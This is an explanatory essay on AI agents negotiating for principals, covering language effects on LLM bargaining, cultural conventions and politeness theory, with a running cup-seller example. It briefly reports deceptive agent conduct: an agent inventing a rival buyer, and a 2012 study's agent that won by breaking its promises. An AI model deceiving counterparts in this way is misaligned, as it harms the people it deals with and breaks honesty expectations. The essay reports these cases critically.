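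"Get me the best price you can" resembles the dial in that it names a goal and leaves the method to the agent. A principal can therefore benefit from an invented rival buyer and say they never asked for one. Writing out rules of conduct removes that excuse. The researchers also found that strongly worded prohibitions about the specific task reduced cheating the most, though they usually didn't eliminate it. "Never invent another buyer" should therefore work better than "be honest". But a principal who would welcome the lie won't write that rule, which is a reason for the developer or the marketplace to supply it.

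Delegation can also make people more generous. In *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021), participants played a game in which a group must pay enough into a common pot to avoid a shared loss. They tended to choose agents that benefited the group, and cooperation rose. But in an earlier experiment with human delegates by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, principals tended to choose the people who would give away the least, according to *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*.

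The type of game may explain part of this difference. A selfish agent in the common-pot game puts its own principal at risk, while cheating on a die roll pays every time. Negotiation resembles both games. The cup seller gains if the buyer believes a false claim about her costs, but both sides gain from finding the later delivery date, which requires some trust.

The buyer may also behave differently after learning that a machine is bargaining for the seller. The same article cites work by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of a person. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) report an experiment with 1,198 people. Participants treated a machine partner considerably better when they knew that a human would receive its earnings. The cup seller's agent would therefore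 do well to mention early that it is bargaining for a small workshop.

Some principals may prefer to hide that they are using an AI. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), participants delegated 42% of their decisions in economic games to an AI when the delegation was hidden and 38% when it was open. The gap is small, but a preference for hiding AI use would conflict with the openness that a minimum standard of honesty would probably require.

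An agent could also try to win trust by appearing local. de Melo and Terada (2019), in *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, found that people in Japan and the United States cooperated less with machines than with humans, and that changing the apparent ethnicity of a machine's virtual face reduced the gap. Machines that displayed cooperative emotions, such as joy after both sides cooperated, got as much cooperation as humans did, even when they seemed to come from another culture. For the cup seller, a friendly manner is therefore a better choice than pretending to be local, which could mislead the buyer about who is on the other side.

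## Checking which bargaining habits the model brings in each language

The cup seller has tried her agent in English and likes how it bargains. Now a buyer in Seoul wants to negotiate in Korean, so she gives the agent the same limits and instructions. Experiments with language models suggest that the change of language can still affect what the agent offers, how far it gives way, and whether it closes a deal.

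### The same sale in English and Korean

In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, Eom and Khandwekar (2026) had two copies of Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash bargain as buyer and seller, in either English or Korean. They used 12 listings from an American dataset of classified ads, two each for housing, furniture, cars, bikes, phones and electronics. Some sellers needed cash quickly and others didn't. Buyers had instructions to be cooperative, instructions to be headstrong, or no instructions about manner. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 432 attempted negotiations, two of which failed for technical reasons.

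The seller opened at the listing price, and the buyer and seller then took turns for up to 16 messages. With each message, the model had to state its move and price in a fixed format, so the researchers could follow the offers without interpreting the wording.

The pairs agreed in 52.5% of the English negotiations and 77.3% of the Korean ones. Buyers made almost the same opening offers in both languages, and the difference arose later, mainly because sellers conceded more in Korean. If a buyer hoped to pay $60 for a bike and the seller hoped for $100, the seller lowered their price about $14 more in Korean than in English, while the buyer raised their offer about $3 less.

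The language gap depended heavily on what the buyer's instructions were. Eom and Khandwekar also repeated the whole experiment with a second model, Qwen3.7 Flash:

| Buyer's instruction | Gemini, English | Gemini, Korean | Qwen, English | Qwen, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 98.6% | 98.6% | 48.6% | 63.9% |
| None | 25.0% | 73.6% | 22.2% | 36.1% |
| Headstrong | 34.0% | 59.7% | 33.3% | 45.8% |

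With Gemini, the headstrong instruction raised the agreement rate by 9 points in English but lowered it by 14 in Korean, compared with no instruction. Testing it only in English would mislead a principal about its effect in Korean.

The behavior of the buyers with no instruction may explain this odd result. In English, they reached only 4 deals in 36 attempts when the seller was in no hurry. In most of the failures, the buyer treated its target price as a hard limit and walked out. The headstrong instruction at least made clear that the buyer could concede, though slowly and only to avoid losing the deal.

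Walking out may not have been a mistake. The buyer's target was lower than the seller's, so any deal required at least one side to miss its target. If both targets had been reservation prices, no price would have been acceptable to both sides, and both agents should have left. The agreement rate in this experiment therefore mostly measures how readily the agents accepted prices worse than their targets. Some principals would want that and others would strongly object, so the higher agreement rate in Korean doesn't mean that Gemini negotiates better in Korean.

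Qwen showed a similar but weaker pattern. Agreement rose from 34.7% in English to 48.6% in Korean, but the margin of error extends down to no difference. Sellers again conceded more in Korean, though the difference between languages was about a third as large as it was for Gemini's sellers. The increase was similar for all three kinds of buyer, and the headstrong instruction raised agreement in both languages. If the cup seller switches to another model, she can't rely on her earlier tests.

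### Why the agreed prices are hard to compare

On a scale where 0 is the buyer's target and 1 is the seller's, Gemini's agreed prices averaged 0.51 in English and 0.26 in Korean. These averages include only negotiations that ended in a deal, and Gemini reached deals in different cases in the two languages. The 0.25 difference is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much a seller loses by negotiating in Korean.

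Suppose ten buyers each want cups in four weeks, and each cup costs the seller $8.00. Five buyers would pay up to $12.00 and five up to $9.00. In English, the agent holds firm, selling to the first five at $10.50 and losing the others. In Korean, it makes the same five sales at $10.50 and also sells to the others at $8.50. The average price falls from $10.50 in English to $9.50 in Korean, although the first five buyers pay the same in both languages. The seller earns more in Korean. Counting each impasse as zero, her profit per cup averages $1.25 across the ten buyers in English and $1.50 in Korean.

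The cooperative buyers allow a fairer comparison, because they reached a deal in 71 of 72 negotiations in each language. Their prices were also lower in Korean, averaging 0.70 compared with 0.94 in English when sellers were in no hurry, and 0.43 compared with 0.75 when sellers needed cash. Eom and Khandwekar did not test this difference separately, but it suggests that the sellers did give up money in Korean, at least to cooperative buyers.

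### Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati

Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Bargaining*, ran 4,320 games of three kinds in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati. In the first, the ultimatum game, one side proposed how to split 100 units, and both got nothing if the other refused. The second was an ordinary sale with a bargaining zone of 20 units. In the third, each side held two kinds of item and could swap them.

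| | English | Hindi | Punjabi | Gujarati |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game: acceptance rate | 93.1% | 88.3% | 86.7% | 84.4% |
| Ultimatum game: average first offer | 43.3 | 45.1 | 38.0 | 43.2 |
| Sale: seller's gain, out of 20 | 7.1 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Exchange: number of items traded | 16.1 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.8 |

In the ultimatum game, acceptance was significantly lower in Punjabi and Gujarati than in English, while the difference for Hindi could be due to chance. First offers were clearly lower only in Punjabi. In the sale, the split between buyer and seller did not differ significantly by language, and nearly every game ended in a deal. So an agent's bargaining could vary by language in one kind of negotiation and stay much the same in another.

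Agents traded significantly more items in all three Indian languages than in English, which Sinha and colleagues interpret as richer exploration. But the extra trading created no joint gain, because each side's score was the number of items it held at the end, and the two scores always added up to 60.

The models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Newer models have replaced all of them, so these figures can't be used to predict what a current agent would do in Punjabi. Among these four, the choice of model could matter far more than the language. When selling in English, GPT-4o gained 19 to 20 of the 20 units, while GPT-3.5 Turbo gained less than one.

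Researchers have seen similar shifts in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side is tempted to betray the other but both do better if neither does. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that models' preferred strategies varied with the language of the prompt. In *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025), agents with cooperative and selfish personas behaved inconsistently across languages.

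### Models compared with people

An agent may also bargain differently from its principal when both use the same language. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, a study led from Google DeepMind, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 216 people in the United States trade coloured chips in groups of three. The players privately valued the colours differently, so trading could make everyone better off. The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models.

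In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the possible gain and GPT-4o agents achieved 62%, but they bargained differently. People mostly asked for about as many chips as they offered. The models made more conciliatory proposals, sometimes offering up to five chips for one, and more often proposed trades that would leave them worse off. Other models usually accepted these proposals.

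People and models never played in the same group, so the experiment can't show how a person would respond to such offers. Qian and colleagues worry that a tougher counterpart could exploit the models. They suggest that training on cooperative conversations may have taught models to avoid friction, but they can't confirm this. Players made structured offers and didn't converse freely, and the models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are old.

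*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and models negotiated the sale of a house. The seller would accept as little as $225,000, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People typically settled at the midpoint, $230,000. Two of the four small OpenAI models typically settled at $225,000, which gave the whole gain to the buyer, and their sellers often revealed their lowest price early. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) also found that model sellers were more accommodating overall than model buyers. The extra concessions that Gemini's sellers made in Korean may therefore be a stronger form of a habit that some models already have in English.

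Not every model is soft, though. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 94.9% of possible deals as a seller but only 86.4% as a buyer, partly because it walked away more often. The English buyers in Eom and Khandwekar's experiment ran on a later model from the same family and behaved similarly. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models and found that the leading ones closed nearly every possible deal but differed in how much they gained.

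Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *The Illusion of Rationality* that each model settled into its own bargaining habits, and that first offers strongly predicted the final deal. But in the Korean experiment, outcomes differed even though first offers hardly did, so a principal who checks only an agent's first offers could miss the change.

### What might cause the differences

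Models may pick up customs along with a language, because they learn from what people have written, and people may bargain, refuse and apologise differently in different languages. Two results are consistent with this. In Eom and Khandwekar's transcripts, as labelled by a second model, sellers softened 11.7% of their face-threatening moves, such as refusals, in Korean and 3.6% in English. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) found that older models' moral judgements varied with the language and did not simply follow English norms everywhere.

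But such explanations are easy to come up with after seeing the results, and none of these experiments traced a change in bargaining to particular training text. If Korean text had made Gemini favor harmony, both sides might be expected to yield more, but the buyers yielded slightly less. They may have had less need to yield because the sellers were giving way. Indian customs in general also don't explain why first offers were lower in Punjabi but not in Hindi.

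Translation is another possible cause. Eom and Khandwekar translated the instructions along with the conversation, and "headstrong" may sound firmer in one language than in the other. Yet the gap was also large when the buyer had no persona and the seller no urgency, with agreement at 11% in English and 50% in Korean, and the translated personas can't explain that result. But the sentence giving each agent its target price was also in Korean, and a slightly softer phrase for "target price" might have made buyers less likely to treat it as a limit.

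Sinha and colleagues wrote their instructions in English and still found differences between languages. In the ultimatum game, they also tried writing the instruction about language in the target language's own script, and the pattern stayed much the same. So translated instructions probably aren't the whole explanation, although this check used older models and a simpler game.

Finally, a model may just be less skilled in some languages. In *The Price of Thought*, Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues (2025) had models divide items that each side valued differently, in English, German and Italian. They scored the models out of 100 on both following the rules and reaching a good deal. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 59 in English, 42 in German and 29 in Italian. GPT-5 scored 88, 86 and 78 with reasoning on and 32, 20 and 34 with it off, so whether a model reasons before answering can matter more than the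 language.

The open-weight models also did most of their reasoning in English, even when they negotiated in German or Italian, while Claude mostly reasoned in the language of the task. An agent that writes in German may therefore have planned its offer in English, which makes it harder to tell which language its habits come from.

*Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026), a later study of 14 games in 30 languages, found smaller gaps for the best commercial models. GPT-5.4 scored 92 in both English and Maltese, although the web contains very little Maltese. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84 in English and 70 in Spanish, so wide use of a language doesn't guarantee a score close to the English one. The study ran each language only once, few of its games involved bargaining, and it did not include Korean, Hindi, Punjabi or Gujarati. *mmPISA-bench* (2026), which used school-style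 questions in 43 languages, found that Claude was 5 points less accurate in Thai than in English and cost 2.2 times as much to run.

A seller's agent may close more deals because it has learned a conciliatory custom, or because it lacks the skill to keep track of its position and gives way too early. The present evidence can't separate these two causes for Korean, and both may contribute. The fix depends on the cause, because rewording an instruction may correct a bad translation but won't make a model better at arithmetic or planning.

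### No evidence about Korean or Indian negotiators

No Korean or Indian negotiators took part in these experiments. In Eom and Khandwekar's Korean version, a model bargained with a copy of itself over American goods at dollar prices. Sinha and colleagues also had models play each other, and they warn that their results reflect patterns in training data and are not evidence about the people who speak these languages.

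Differences between models are another reason to be cautious about using them to predict how people bargain. In Korean, the headstrong instruction made Gemini's buyers less likely to agree and Qwen's more likely. At least one of these models must be a poor guide to how a stubborn Korean buyer behaves, and the experiment doesn't show which. A principal who expects a Punjabi trader to open low because a model did would be mistaking a quirk of old software for evidence about the trader.

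### Auditing an agent before using it

The cup seller, or whoever supplies her agent, can find out what changes in Korean with a test along these lines:

1. Write a set of cases in which the tester knows both sides' limits, including some where no deal is possible. Give the agent its reservation price and the price it hopes for as two separate numbers, so that it is less likely to walk out over a missed hope.
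2. Let an ordinary program play the buyer, with fixed rules for making and accepting offers. Zhang and colleagues built their test this way. When two copies of a model bargain with each other, as in the Korean experiment, the tester can't tell which of them changed.
3. Run the agent without a persona in four versions: instructions in English or Korean, each with a conversation in English or Korean. If the offers change when only the instructions do, the translation is a likely cause. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a plan for a study of running costs, also treats the language of reasoning as a separate setting, which is worth copying if the model allows it.
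4. Add the persona and measure what it changes in each language. For Gemini's headstrong buyers, the two effects were 23 points apart, a warning sign that the overall agreement rate would have hidden.
5. Record every offer, who ended the talks and whether the agent broke a limit. Then work out the average gain over all cases where a deal was possible, with each impasse as zero. Report the cases with no bargaining zone separately.
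6. Include an agent with orders to keep making offers but never accept one. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) used this check because a tough negotiator and one that simply refuses can both have agreement rates near zero. A disagreeable GPT-4o agent accepted only 1% of the time but moved from its opening offer in 90% of runs, so it was still negotiating.
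7. Ask a fluent speaker who knows the trade to read the instructions and a sample of messages, without seeing the results first. A number won't reveal that a refusal sounds rude.

The tester needs enough repeated runs to tell a real shift from chance, and should write down the exact version of the model. Eom and Khandwekar recorded only the provider's general name for their model, so anyone repeating the experiment may get a different version. The tester needs to repeat the audit whenever the model or the instructions change.

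### When a persona does not carry over

Suppose the audit shows that an agent told to be "firm but friendly" earns the seller $2.00 a cup in English and $1.20 in Korean, against the same simulated buyers. The first thing to try is replacing the description with actions, such as "open at $11.00, come down by no more than 30 cents at a time, and ask me before going below $8.60". The Korean version still needs testing on new cases, because wording adjusted to fit the old cases may work only on them.

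If the agent still concedes too early, the developer can have an ordinary program choose each offer and the language model write the message around it. According to Hakimov and colleagues, Xia and colleagues tried this arrangement and it substantially improved both deal rates and profits. It suits haggling over one price better than negotiating over several issues, where the program would also have to identify useful trades.

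The agent could also plan and bargain in English and translate the messages. This may preserve its tested habits, but translation can lose hints in either direction, and the combined system needs its own audit. If nothing works, the developer should withdraw the persona in that language or have the principal approve each offer. The developer should at least tell a seller who chose "firm" from a menu that the choice has no reliable effect in Korean.

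The two versions can sound different. The seller may want longer greetings and gentler refusals in Korean, and a Korean-speaking colleague may advise her to use them. But her limits should be the same in both languages, and so should the 40 cents a cup she has set aside for goodwill, unless she decides this buyer is worth more.

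## Working out the other side's conventions without stereotyping

The cup seller can't learn how the buyer in Seoul bargains by testing her own agent in Korean. When the first message arrives, her agent has the buyer's country and language and perhaps the name of a firm. It needs more specific information, such as whether this buyer says no in plain words or will answer a direct question about priorities. Research on groups can supply a first guess, but the agent has to learn the rest from the buyer.

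### Dignity, face and honor

Psychologists have long divided cultures into individualist and collectivist ones. *Within- and between-culture variation* (Leung and Cohen, 2011) splits the collectivist group into honor and face cultures, according to where a person's worth comes from. In a dignity culture, everyone has a worth that nobody can take away, and people answer to their own conscience. In an honor culture, people must earn and defend respect as members of a family or group, and they can lose it. In a face culture, others grant respect to those who are humble, observe rank and keep the group in harmony.

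Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *KODIS*, expect people in dignity cultures, which are typically Western, to shrug off an insult. They expect people in honor cultures, typically in the Middle East or South America, to respond with hot anger, and people in face cultures, typically in East Asia, to stop showing emotion.

These descriptions can mislead an agent about how people bargain. Aslani, Brett and colleagues (2016), in *Dignity, face, and honor cultures*, had people in the United States, China and Qatar negotiate a new business relationship with someone from their own country. The Chinese and Qatari negotiators relied more on competitive strategies than the Americans did. An agent that expected a new Chinese supplier to open softly because face cultures value harmony would have been wrong, though these negotiators might treat an old partner more gently.

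Researchers also disagree about how well the three types can be told apart. *A Measurement Model for Dignity, Face, and Honor Cultural Norms* (Yao, Ramirez-Marin et al., 2017) presents a questionnaire that distinguished people from the three regions in a sample covering 26 cultures. But *Is an Emphasis on Dignity, Honor and Face more an Attribute…* (Smith, Easterbrook et al., 2020) describes an earlier eight-nation survey in which related questions worked less well, because people from supposed honor and face countries rated the honor and face statements similarly.

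Smith and colleagues, who surveyed students in 24 nations, think it unhelpful to call any nation "an honor culture". They think every group has all three ways of thinking (dignity, face and honor), and that groups differ in how often circumstances bring out each one. A buyer in Seoul might defend his standing if someone slights him in front of his boss, but ignore the same remark from a stranger's software.

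### How much a country reveals about a person

Business courses often rely on the national culture scores of Geert Hofstede, who compared employees' values across countries. *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013), a critique of this approach, cites a recalculation of his data in which nationality explained about 2 to 4% of the differences between individuals' values. Hofstede's own figure was 4.2%. In *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (2016), Taras, Steel and Kirkman combined 558 studies and found that country explained more than this, but about 80% of the variation was still within countries.

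These percentages allow a rough estimate of how often an agent would be right if it used nationality to guess which of two people scores higher on some value. Suppose scores follow a bell curve in every country, and compare a country whose average is a standard deviation above the typical national average with one whose average is equally far below. If nationality explains 4% of the variation, a random person from the first country will outscore a random person from the second about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If it explains 20%, the figure is about 76%.

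Country may be a better guide to conventions than to values, because people often follow customs, such as polite refusals, that they don't personally care about. But conventions also depend on the situation. In *Toward a Culture-by-Context Perspective on Negotiation*, Gelfand, Brett and colleagues (2013) had students in Taiwan and the United States negotiate a catering deal, either alone or in teams of two. They scored each deal on a scale where 1 meant that no other deal would have been better for both sides. Taiwanese students scored 0.90 alone and 0.64 in teams. Americans scored 0.75 alone and 0.86 in teams, a difference that could have been due to chance. The researchers think that being watched by a teammate strengthened the Taiwanese students' concern for harmony and led them to settle too early.

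Only 15 Taiwanese negotiations in that experiment ended in a deal, so the scores are shaky. The other half ended in impasse, compared with 7% in the United States. The researchers suspected that people had no way to judge whether an offer was acceptable, so in a second experiment they gave everyone a bottom line, and only one negotiation in either country failed. An agent that had learned "Taiwanese buyers walk away half the time" from the first experiment would have mistaken an effect of the exercise for a national trait.

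### Starting with a guess and revising it

An agent can still use a buyer's nationality as a weak first guess about their bargaining conventions, provided it lets the buyer's behaviour overrule that guess. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how fast that can happen.

Suppose nationality suggests a 70% chance that the buyer refuses indirectly. The agent proposes a larger order and then payment in advance, and the buyer answers each with a flat no. Someone who follows the indirect convention would be that blunt with probability 0.2, and someone who follows the direct one with probability 0.6. Multiply each starting probability by the chance of seeing two blunt refusals:

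Indirect: 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.028

Direct: 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.108

The chance that the buyer follows the indirect convention is now 0.028 ÷ (0.028 + 0.108), or about 21%, down from 44% after the first refusal. The two short messages therefore count for more in this estimate than the buyer's nationality.

These numbers are invented, and the answer depends on them. With a starting guess of 90%, two refusals would leave the agent at 50%. With the original starting guess, but with indirect negotiators being blunt 40% of the time instead of 20%, the agent would end at 51%. The calculation also assumes that the second refusal is independent of the first. If the buyer pasted the same stock reply twice, the second adds no evidence, and the agent should stay at 44%.

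A 21% chance can still matter. Suppose the buyer later answers the offer of late delivery with "we will consider it". If the agent mistakes a polite no for real interest, or the reverse, the pair loses the $1,000 that the later date is worth. A 21% risk of that mistake is an expected loss of $210, which far outweighs the trouble of asking one polite question.

The agent should also keep a separate estimate for each convention. If a buyer bluntly refuses twice, the agent learns how this buyer says no, but little about whether the buyer treats an opening price as firm or thinks an equal split is fair. A note such as "refused plainly twice" is more useful than "not a typical Korean", and less insulting if the buyer reads it.

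### Reading moods across countries

Revising a guess works only if the agent reads the evidence correctly, and emotional signals are especially hard to read. To build KODIS, a collection that can be used to test this, Hale and colleagues recruited 4,061 people from more than 75 countries to play out a scripted dispute. A buyer had ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believed the seller had sent the wrong one. The seller believed the jersey was right and that no refunds were allowed. Each had heard that the other had posted damaging reviews. They could bargain over the refund, both reviews and an apology, and each player decided beforehand how many points each item was worth.

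About 18% of the disputes ended in impasse, although walking out usually cost the players money. In a similar deal-making exercise, only 3.5% did. Anger also seems to work differently in the two settings. In deal-making, it often signals that someone has reached their limit, and draws a concession. In the disputes that failed, sellers responded to the buyers' anger with their own, and the buyers became angrier. An agent therefore needs to know whether it is making a sale or handling a complaint before it considers what anger means in the buyer's country.

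Hale and colleagues used a dignity, face and honor questionnaire to sort the countries with enough participants into five clusters:

- Poland, Greece, Mexico and Turkey
- the Netherlands, Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada
- Italy, France and Portugal
- Nigeria and South Africa
- Sweden

Sweden's separate placement is based on only a few people, since Swedes took part in just 12 of the human pairs. No East Asian country appears in any cluster, so the clusters provide little evidence about the region that researchers most associate with face.

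The team then had GPT-4o rate the emotions in each message and used those ratings to predict how satisfied people felt about the result, the process, their partner and themselves. They fitted the prediction model to half of the dialogues between Americans and tested it on other dialogues. The table gives the share of the variation in satisfaction that the model explained, where 1 means all of it.

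| Country | Pairs from the same country | Pairs from different countries |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.236 | 0.227 |
| United Kingdom | 0.188 | 0.215 |
| Canada | 0.211 | 0.214 |
| Mexico | 0.137 | 0.170 |
| South Africa | 0.047 | 0.157 |

For pairs of South Africans the prediction was nearly useless, and Hale and colleagues can't tell why. GPT-4o may have misjudged the emotion in South African messages, for instance by seeing too much anger, or the same emotion may affect South African negotiations differently. Based on other research, they think both are probably true. They want people from each country to label the messages, but better labels would fix only the first problem.

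Even among Americans, more than three quarters of the variation remained unexplained. An agent that thinks a buyer sounds annoyed should therefore check before offering a discount to placate them. Inferring a speaker's culture from a conversation is even harder. USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Conflict Scenario*, a page about the project behind KODIS, lists this as an objective, but it reports results only on recognising emotion and predicting impasse early.

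### Earlier agents that learned from country data

Well before language models could negotiate, researchers built agents that start from country data and adjust to the individual. Haim, Gal and colleagues (2012), in *A Cultural Sensitive Agent for Human-Computer Negotiation*, used a board game in which players use up a coloured chip for each step towards a goal. Players trade chips to get the colours they need, but the deals aren't binding. After agreeing, both sides choose simultaneously how many of the promised chips to send.

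The agent learned from earlier games in Lebanon, the United States and Israel how likely people in each country were to accept an offer and to keep a promise. It then played one game with each of 157 students, who had been told to expect human opponents. During each game it also tracked its partner's reliability, giving the latest round a weight of 30% and the record so far 70%. A partner with a record of 0.7 who scored 0.2 in the next round would drop to 0.55.

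| Country | Agent's points | People's points | Agent's reliability | People's reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon | 132.6 | 94.9 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| United States | 192.6 | 75.8 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Israel | 152.8 | 97.9 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

The agent won in all three countries, but partly by breaking its word. It mostly stopped keeping promises once it could reach the goal without help. In one game in Lebanon, where people in the data usually kept their promises, it agreed to a trade, sent nothing and received the chips it needed. Each person in this experiment played only one game against the agent, but the cup seller hopes for repeat orders, so an agent that used cultural knowledge this way would be too risky for her.

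An earlier agent, by contrast, kept its promises so reliably that people in Lebanon could take advantage of it and outperformed it, according to *An adaptive agent for negotiating with people in different cultures* (Gal, Kraus and colleagues, 2011).

The country data could also be a very poor guide to new people. In the earlier games, Americans who didn't need their partner's help had a reliability of only 0.10. New American players in that position against the agent scored 0.69. The agent began warily and became more reliable as its partners proved better than expected. The earlier players had faced different opponents, so the low figure probably reflected how they responded to those opponents as much as how Americans behave. Haim and colleagues compared their agent with people but not with a version that lacked country data, so it is unclear how much starting from that data helped.

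### When both sides adapt

Even an agent that correctly guesses the buyer's conventions may go wrong by switching to them, because the buyer may be switching too. Adair, Taylor and Tinsley surveyed American and Japanese professionals who had negotiated with each other. *Culture in Negotiation*, an article from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, reports that both groups typically adjusted too far. Each expected the other to bargain as they would at home and overlooked that the other would also adjust. As a result, their approaches clashed over things like how directly to share information. The survey relied on what people remembered, so it can't show how much money these clashes cost.

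In the cup sale, a direct buyer and an indirect seller might both switch to the other's style out of consideration and end up as mismatched as before. The buyer would stop asking questions and start hinting through offers, just as the seller started taking every offer literally and waiting for questions.

A little arithmetic shows why good intentions don't solve this. Say that one side is direct and the other indirect, and that each either keeps its style or switches completely. They match only if exactly one of them switches. If each switches with probability *p*, without knowing what the other will do, the chance of a match is

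2*p*(1 − *p*)

which is never more than 50%. Two copies of one model with the same instruction to "adapt to the other side's culture" could do even worse, because both might switch every time. An agent can lower the risk by responding to the messages it actually receives and not to the sender's nationality, and by changing its style a little at a time. Even matching styles may not be enough, as the lower joint gains of the US–Japanese pairs suggest.

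Studying the other culture beforehand has mixed effects too. The Program on Negotiation's *Overcoming Cultural Barriers in Negotiation* (2015) describes an experiment by Lee, Adair and Seo in which North Americans and East Asians negotiated the sale of a car. Some read about the other side's culture and negotiating norms, and others thought about what alternatives the other side had. Those who read about the culture claimed more value for themselves, but the reading did not help pairs create more value by trading across issues. The researchers suspect that thinking about stereotypes made people more competitive.

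Imai and Gelfand's study of cultural intelligence suggests something similar. Their questionnaire measured knowledge of other cultures, awareness of one's own assumptions, motivation to deal with unfamiliar cultures, and flexibility in speech and manner. When they considered all four together, only motivation predicted how often negotiators responded to one kind of useful information with another, such as answering a stated priority with an offer that covered several issues. But the knowledge questions asked about topics like marriage systems and arts and crafts, so someone could score well without knowing how people bargain in Seoul, for example.

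Awareness of one's assumptions did not predict these exchanges either, which suggests that careful updating may not be enough. Mor et al. (2013) describe people with this awareness as questioning their cultural assumptions and adjusting their mental models during and after an encounter, much as the Bayesian agent does. But people rated themselves, and they may be poor judges of how often they question their own assumptions. The link between cultural intelligence and profit was also indirect, through the exchange of information. The correlation between a pair's overall cultural intelligence and its joint profit was −0.04, practically zero.

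A language model probably has plenty of facts about other cultures. It has no obvious equivalent of enjoying the company of people from those cultures, but a developer can make it persist. For example, the developer can have it ask a question, then make two offers, before it concludes that a buyer won't reveal any priorities.

### Keep, adapt or ask

An agent that keeps its principal's style is predictable. A counterpart who has prepared for a direct foreign negotiator will meet one, and neither side has to guess whether the other is imitating it. But the agent may give offence or miss a hint, and it will keep doing so if it never learns the other side's conventions.

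Adapting avoids some of that, and works best when it is based on what this particular counterpart has done. If the buyer has responded to two direct questions with new offers instead of answers, the agent has a good reason to try offers, and a much better one than a Korean address alone. People may also bargain differently with foreigners than with people from their own country, as Adler and Graham found on some of their measures, so even an accurate account of business inside Korea may not fit a Korean buyer writing to a workshop abroad.

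Asking the other side gets the most information for the least effort. The Program on Negotiation suggests an introductory call to discuss expectations for the talks, and one of its contributors, Jeswald Salacuse, says that foreign suppliers usually welcome interest in their customs. But asking about procedure is itself direct, and the Americans in the mixed transcripts failed to get their Japanese counterparts to discuss how the talks should proceed. A counterpart may also give a false answer to gain an advantage.

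The agent can make the question easier to answer by describing its own habit first: "When something doesn't suit us we say so plainly, and we mean no offence. How will I know when something doesn't suit you?" It should ask about only one or two conventions, where a mistake would seriously harm the negotiation. A questionnaire on Korean culture would be tiresome, and the buyer may not consider himself an expert on it.

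None of these studies compared the three policies directly. It seems most sensible to start in the principal's own polite style, ask early about anything costly, and adapt when the counterpart's behaviour gives reason to. Meanwhile, the agent can write one message that suits both styles: "We can do four weeks at $10.50 or eight weeks at $9.20. Does either date suit you better?" A direct buyer can answer the question, and an indirect one can reply with another offer. Because the prices differ by only $1.30, the message also doesn't reveal the seller's full saving of $1.50.

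### When the counterpart sends an agent too

The buyer's messages may come from software whose bargaining style reflects little of the buyer's own. For example, a Korean firm might use a model that rejects offers bluntly because of its training, its instructions or the language it is writing in.

This changes the earlier calculation. Suppose the buyer's agent gives a flat no with probability 0.6 whatever its principal would do. Two blunt refusals are then equally likely under both conventions:

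0.7 × 0.36 ÷ (0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.36) = 0.7

The estimate for the human buyer stays at 70%, because from the refusals the seller's agent has learned only how to read the buyer's agent. It should ask whether it is dealing with software and who approves the deal, and keep separate notes on the software and the approver. If the buyer takes over to discuss the final terms, the seller's agent should go back to its first guess about how the buyer says no and start learning again.

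## Reading and writing polite and indirect messages

Even if the cup seller's agent knows that a buyer tends to refuse indirectly, it still has to work out whether a particular "we will consider it carefully" is a no. It also has to write refusals that the buyer will understand without taking offence. Politeness theory, from linguistics, is a good starting point because it offers an explanation of why people so often avoid saying no outright.

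### How politeness theory works

Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson based their politeness theory on the idea of face, which they divided into the wish to be liked and approved of (positive face) and the wish to act without interference (negative face). Some acts go against at least one of these wishes however the speaker words them. Telling a potter that her glaze looks cheap threatens her wish for approval. Asking a buyer to reply by Friday slightly limits his freedom. A refusal can go against both wishes, since it blocks what the other person wanted and may suggest that the request was unreasonable.

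Three factors make such a threat heavier: the social distance between the two people, the power that the listener has over the speaker, and the size of the imposition, as their culture ranks it. Brown and Levinson added them together:

weight of the threat = distance + power + imposition

These have no natural units, so the sum is only useful for comparing cases. Suppose the seller has asked $10.50 a cup for delivery in four weeks, the buyer offers $8.20, and the seller's agent decides to refuse. If the buyer runs the next stall at the market, "that's too low" will probably do no harm. If the buyer is a department store that has never ordered from the seller before, the distance and the power are both greater, and the same refusal needs more care.

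Speakers tend to choose gentler options as the threat grows. The bluntest option is to say the thing plainly. Speakers can also add friendliness, for instance by stressing what they and the listener have in common, or show deference by apologising, giving a reason and leaving the listener a way out. More cautious speakers hint, which lets them deny the meaning later, and the most cautious say nothing.

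### One refusal at three levels of directness

| Level | Message | Main gain | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | "No, we won't sell at $8.20 for four weeks." | Nobody can mistake it for a yes. | The buyer may feel rebuked, and has nothing new to discuss. |
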